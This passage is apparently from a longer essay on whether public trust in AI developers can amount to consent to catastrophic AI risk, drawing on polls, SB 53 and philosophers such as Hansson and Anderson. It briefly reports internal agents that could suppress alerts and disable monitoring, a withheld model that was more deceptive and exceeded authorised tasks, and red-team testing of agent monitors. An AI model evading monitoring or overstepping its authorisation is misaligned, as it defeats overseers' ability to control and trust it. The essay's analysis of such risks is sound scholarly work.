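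Even a sincere developer may not know about every incident. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer in that position might report every incident it knows of and still miss some, as the chemical company would if a valve could switch off its own failure counter.

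### Which way the developers' interests pull

The chemical company had a simple interest in making the danger seem small. AI developers' interests are more mixed and vary with the kind of statement, because a frightening description of a model can also advertise it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic announced a large jump in its Mythos model's cyber capabilities before releasing the model. In doing so, Anthropic warned people who defend computer systems, but it also told customers and investors that it had built something powerful.

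| A developer's statement | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards work" | Sales and freedom to release models | Little, unless someone proves it false |
| "Our model has dangerous abilities" | Investment and attention | Sales, if regulators restrict the model |
| "AI could cause a catastrophe" | Influence over new rules, and perhaps rules that burden rivals | Public support for AI in general |
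| "Our model failed our own safety tests" | A reputation for care | Sales and customers' confidence |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers. Developers with revenue below $500 million have to publish only a less stringent transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law therefore fits poorly with the common suspicion that large developers ask for regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Large developers may still have preferred this law to a stricter one, since the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

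Listeners should therefore discount some of a developer's claims more than others. Claims that safeguards work need the most support, because the developer benefits from them and outsiders find them hard to test. Claims about what a model can do need checking for both exaggeration and understatement, but customers can try a released model themselves.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI may have acted against its own interest by giving up the release and admitting a failure, much like a person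 who gives testimony against interest.

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI gave up little. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so even a company with no concern for safety might have withheld it. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to withhold the first model also came two months after the Hugging Face attack and in the same month that California announced its investigation, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

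An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's safety standards are real or just for show, and that a company with real standards would shelve such a model 60 per cent of the time. If a company with sham standards would do so only 2 per cent of the time, the news should make the observer about 97 per cent confident that the standards are real. If the threat of an investigation raises that 2 per cent to 20, the observer's confidence should rise only from 50 to 75 per cent. In either case, the news is evidence mainly about GPT-6.1 and does not show that the model released in its place is safe.

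### The developers' case for being believed

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the California lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, and had published both technical and independent reports.

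Developers can say more than this in their own defence. They have the best information and would suffer badly from a serious accident. Researchers, customers and rivals can test released models and embarrass a developer that lies about its models. Developers also publish findings that make them look bad, including OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's admission about Mythos 5.2. They have security reasons for keeping some details private, because a full account of a model's safeguards could help criminals defeat them.

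This defence works well for released models. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can show the answers to a journalist the same day. It works less well for internal models and for tests a developer chose not to run or publish. The argument from accidents also has a gap, because a developer that fears losing to a rival may accept a danger it would avoid if it had no competitors.

Developers have also let some outsiders test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and as rivals, each has a reason to find the other's faults. But they share an interest in the industry's reputation, which could lead both to keep quiet about a danger common to all their models. British and American government institutes have less reason to protect that reputation. Charnock and colleagues report that these institutes found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards,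 which the companies then strengthened.

Anthropic also gave David Rein of METR three weeks to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor its internal agents, and he found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A company trying to hide its weaknesses would be unlikely to invite such a test, so the exercise supports Anthropic's claim to be open. The findings also mean that even an honest account from Anthropic before the test would have made those systems sound safer than they were.

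## Whether a public's trust in AI developers could amount to consent

A resident who validly consents to the chemical plant gives up her own right to complain of the danger, but not her neighbour's. If 700 of 1,000 residents trust the company and vote yes, the company still has duties to the other 300, who will breathe the same air. AI developers face this problem on a far larger scale. The 300 could at least move to another town, but moving would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that affects everyone.

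Trust in AI also varies between groups. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 48 per cent of rural Americans did not trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among city dwellers. The figure for people aged 65 and over was also 48 per cent. Gallup (2026) asked instead about trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and found young adults more suspicious. Only 20 per cent of those under 30 trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", compared with 27 per cent of all adults. A developer that treated the average as the public's answer would be disregarding some people's refusal because others trust AI.

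Asking everyone separately would not work either. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to the plant, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Why the medical model transfers badly

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong concept for a company's dealings with groups. The people an engineering project will affect are much harder to identify than the patient whose consent a surgeon needs, and giving them all a veto like the patient's seems unrealistic. Hansson's main objection is that informed consent concentrates on whether people accept a ready-made proposal and neglects their part in the rest of the decision, such as working out what the alternatives should be.

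If AI endangers all of humanity, it is easy to identify the people affected, but they include small children and people not yet born, whom no developer can ask. The objection about ready-made proposals applies more directly, because developers decide what to build and then present the public with a finished model. If people had a say earlier, they might prefer a slower schedule, or systems that do only certain kinds of scientific work, but they can't choose either by saying yes or no to the finished model.

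Hansson accepts that informed consent may still apply to a company's relations with individual customers and employees. A developer can sensibly ask a customer whether it may train a model on her conversations, because she can refuse without deciding for anyone else.

Some groups give consent collectively. International standards on the rights of Indigenous peoples call for their free, prior and informed consent to certain projects on their land. But these communities usually have their own institutions for reaching a decision, and humanity as a whole has none. Hansson seems right that individual consent is unavailable for a danger that everyone shares, but it does not follow that companies may impose the danger without any kind of permission.

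### When a vote can stand in for consent

Democracies regularly impose risks that some citizens voted against. Few people think a government needs every driver's consent before it builds a motorway, even though the motorway will certainly lead to some deaths. One view is that a fair public decision can substitute for individual consent, because the losing side has had an equal say, the law protects its basic rights, and it can try to reverse the decision at the next election.

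This also makes trust easier to defend. Martin's comparison with delegation was weak for companies because they do not act on the residents' behalf, but an elected council is supposed to. Residents could leave the valve records to the council, much as Ana left the sale of her flat to her brother, and could vote the councillors out if they did the job badly.

Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. First, a catastrophe would cross borders, and American voters cannot authorise a risk to people in Kenya. Second, no electorate has clearly made the decision. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about how developers must manage and disclose risks. These laws do not settle how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable or who may impose it, though one could read them as permission to continue under their rules.

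Democratic permission also depends on voters having some way to judge technical claims. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that they do, because they can judge whom to believe without judging the science itself. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can make three assessments:

- expertise, which she ranks on a scale from laypeople up to the leaders of a field;
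- honesty, which conflicts of interest, past dishonesty and selective use of data all call into question;
- epistemic responsibility, meaning that a person answers to other inquirers for what they claim.

The third goes beyond most of what Goldman proposed. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. Someone who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is not an answer. Likewise, if a resident asks why the company's summary leaves out two plants and the manager repeats that the danger is slight, everyone there can tell that he has not answered the question.

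Citizens should then look for a consensus among the experts who pass these tests. Anderson applies the method to climate change, where reviews of published research, surveys of scientists and statements by leading scientific bodies all supported the same conclusion. One review found that 75 per cent of papers endorsed the view that humans are causing climate change or took it for granted, and none rejected it.

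Anderson's method is less helpful with AI. Citizens who used it would discount what developers say about the safety of their own systems, since a stake in being believed is a reason to doubt a speaker's honesty. But there is no consensus about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. Much of the evidence is also inside the companies, so even if outside experts agreed, their agreement would rest only on the evidence they had seen. A public that followed her advice would not believe that the danger is slight, and could at most consent to a danger of unknown size.

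Anderson distinguishes being able to judge experts from being inclined to do so. When people don't use this ability, she blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's habit of distrusting experts whose findings offend their values. The party divide may be a smaller problem for AI than for climate change, at least so far. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that most Democrats and most Republicans think it important to keep AI under human control.

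### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

A citizen who discounts the developers' views will probably turn to independent researchers who study the dangers of AI. These researchers have less to gain from a product launch, but they are not a random sample of people who have considered the question. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on an online forum, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most affected by selection, because people seldom devote a career to a problem they think is imaginary. It gives the example of a survey in which 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all philosophers surveyed.

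This selection effect can be strong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 computer scientists think AI could well cause a catastrophe and 800 do not. If 30 per cent of the worried ones and 2 per cent of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 60 worried members and 16 unworried ones. A survey of the field would then find 79 per cent of its members worried, compared with 20 per cent of all the computer scientists.

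The post argues that selection would occur even among perfectly rational people with the same values, as long as they had come across different evidence and chose their field partly by how important it seemed to them. The example therefore doesn't require anyone to be biased or dishonest. One commenter objects that, by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, rational people who knew one another to be rational would end up agreeing. The post's author replies that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another commenter calls string theory, also among the examples, a poor one, since physicists reliably reach agreement once good evidence is available. That seems a fair reason to worry less about selection in fields that can test their claims, but nobody can test a claim about a future catastrophe in the same way.

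Selection affects the companies' staff too. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to apply for a job building it, so employees probably lean towards thinking developers can manage the danger. Listening to both groups helps, as it did with Guerrero's gun experts. But both have been selected for believing that AI will be very powerful, and neither has much reason to question that.

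Anderson's scale of expertise makes this selection harder to correct for, because it gives most weight to the leading researchers in a field, who may also be the most strongly selected. But she gives some credit to outside scientists with relevant skills, such as a statistician who checks a field's statistics. For AI, computer-security specialists and people who study industrial accidents could do similar work. Selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of experts who hold a view, but not to the evidence they produce. If a safety researcher shows that a model can disable its own monitoring, her reasons for entering the field don't make the demonstration any weaker.

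### What the polls found

Consent can rest on trust only if people have that trust, and most people in the United States do not. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
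| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| What US companies should do about powerful AI systems | Stop until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |

In the whole sample, 86 per cent supported independent standards and only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders, so at least 62 per cent supported the standards without having that trust. Even among the 24 per cent, at least five in eight did not oppose requiring the standards. Trusting a company's leaders apparently does not make most people willing to rely on their word alone.

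Other polls from the same period are consistent with this. The AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) described surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in August and found that people also distrusted the executives promoting the technology. Young Americans seem especially hostile. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports a survey of 1,000 young adults who strongly disliked nine leading technology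 executives.

Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI companies, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

But disliking a company is different from doubting its word, and survey questions about trust also measure different things. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on 13 November for an overall judgement of the people who run major AI companies. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), it asked Britons on 25 September how much confidence they had that AI companies can control their models and prevent people from using them to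 hack confidential data. Someone who thinks a chief executive is perfectly honest might still answer "none" to the British question. That question is closer to what O'Neill recommends because it concerns a particular task.

The timing probably made the results worse for the companies. Most of these polls came within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face and during an election campaign in which many candidates opposed the expansion of AI. But trust was already low in 2025, when Gallup found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Part of the distrust is general, since of all the people and institutions Morning Consult asked about, Americans on balance trusted only themselves, their families and their friends.

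Because trust is low, the public as a whole has not given consent based on trust, though this does not show that developers are untrustworthy. The 24 per cent have not consented either, since telling a pollster that one has "some" trust in a group of executives does not give anyone permission.

### Why using a product is not consent to catastrophe

A developer might answer that people's actions show what they think. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four American adults uses an AI chatbot every day. But it also found that more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than expected a good one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 34 per cent of heavy users answered one question about AI negatively in February and March, and 23 per cent answered it positively.

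People who use AI often tend to have more confidence in it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* describes British findings that 26 per cent of people who used AI weekly saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of those who had never used it. Experience may have reassured the users, or people already relaxed about AI may have been more willing to try it. Either way, using a product that writes good emails gives people little evidence about whether later systems could cause a catastrophe.

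Even a user who trusts the developer completely has not consented to that danger by using the product. Millum and Bromwich's account of consent requires less of people than most, but even on their account a person must at least know that someone is asking for their consent and what they are being asked to consent to. A person who signs up for a chatbot agrees to terms of service, and the sign-up screen includes no request to accept a risk to human survival.

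Someone who gives up chatbots is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before, whereas an airline passenger who accepts some risk of a crash can avoid it by taking the train. David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though someone carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

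Customers pay for the development of more powerful models, which might weaken their complaint if something goes wrong. Similarly, a resident who buys a chemical plant's products is in a slightly awkward position when she objects to its smoke, but she has not accepted the danger on behalf of neighbours who buy nothing.

### How far developers meet the conditions

If most people came to trust AI developers, whether that trust could support consent would depend on the conditions that helped the residents in the plant case. The table applies these conditions to models the public can use and to models developers keep for themselves.

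| Condition | Released models | Models used only inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| A record that outsiders can check | Partly met | Unmet for the public |
| Access for critics | Partly met | Partly met, by invitation |
| Penalties for falsehood | Partly met | Partly met, but lies are harder to detect |
| Freedom for insiders to speak | Partly met | Partly met |
| A real power to refuse or withdraw | Unmet for individuals | Unmet |

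Outsiders can test released models, but they cannot tell which test results a developer left out of the public record. California's confidential summaries about internal models may help the state, but they give the public nothing to check.

Outside testers have found faults in AI models, but they usually need the developer's permission to see more than an ordinary customer can. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that industry leaders agreed to third-party safety assessments of their models at a White House lunch in September. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad assessment could presumably decline it, and a company with nothing to hide would gain less from accepting.

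California's maximum penalty for falsehood, $1 million, is very small for these companies. The European Union's penalties for breaking its rules on general-purpose models are serious, up to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that fine would deter violations worth up to $60 million to the company, but a false assurance that kept a leading model on sale could be worth more.

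California's new law protects some employees who warn officials or managers, but not those who warn the public directly, so the public can infer only a little from employees' silence.

People can refuse some things connected with AI, but only governments could refuse the danger itself, probably several of them acting together. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 per cent in March. A town that turns away a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for electricity, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but that does not prevent a company in California from building it.

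Developers could do much to meet the first four conditions on their own by publishing full test records, inviting hostile reviewers and releasing staff from confidentiality agreements. They cannot meet the fifth alone, because even if a company promised to stop whenever the public objected, the public would still need a way to reach a decision and hold the company to its promise.

### Whether consent is the wrong question

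Many people would say that the public's trust or consent is the wrong test. No developer has asked the public for consent, and no law requires one to. Airlines fly over houses without asking the people inside, and this is acceptable because rules set safety standards, require crashes to be investigated and provide compensation for victims. On this view, AI needs legitimate regulation, and whether the public trusts chief executives is irrelevant. Even if 90 per cent of people trusted them, the other 10 per cent would still deserve protection, and a company that kept to good rules would be doing nothing wrong even if nobody trusted its chief executive.

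This objection is mostly right about consent. It is consistent with Hansson's conclusion and with Quinnipiac's polling, in which far more people wanted independent standards than trusted the companies' leaders. Talk of consent can even do harm if it lets a company treat silence as permission, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with people living near its Nevada tests.

But even with regulation, someone still has to judge what an interested party says. Aviation regulators have decades of crash records to work from, whereas a legislator deciding how strict the rules for AI should be is in much the same position as the residents, because the developers have most of the evidence and would gain from weaker rules. Unlike the residents, legislators can compel a company to open its records. If they do not use that power, the public will be relying on the companies' word as passed on by legislators.

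The public also has to trust whoever makes the rules, and that trust is scarce too. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party on AI. When a Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent chose Congress and 11 per cent chose the president.
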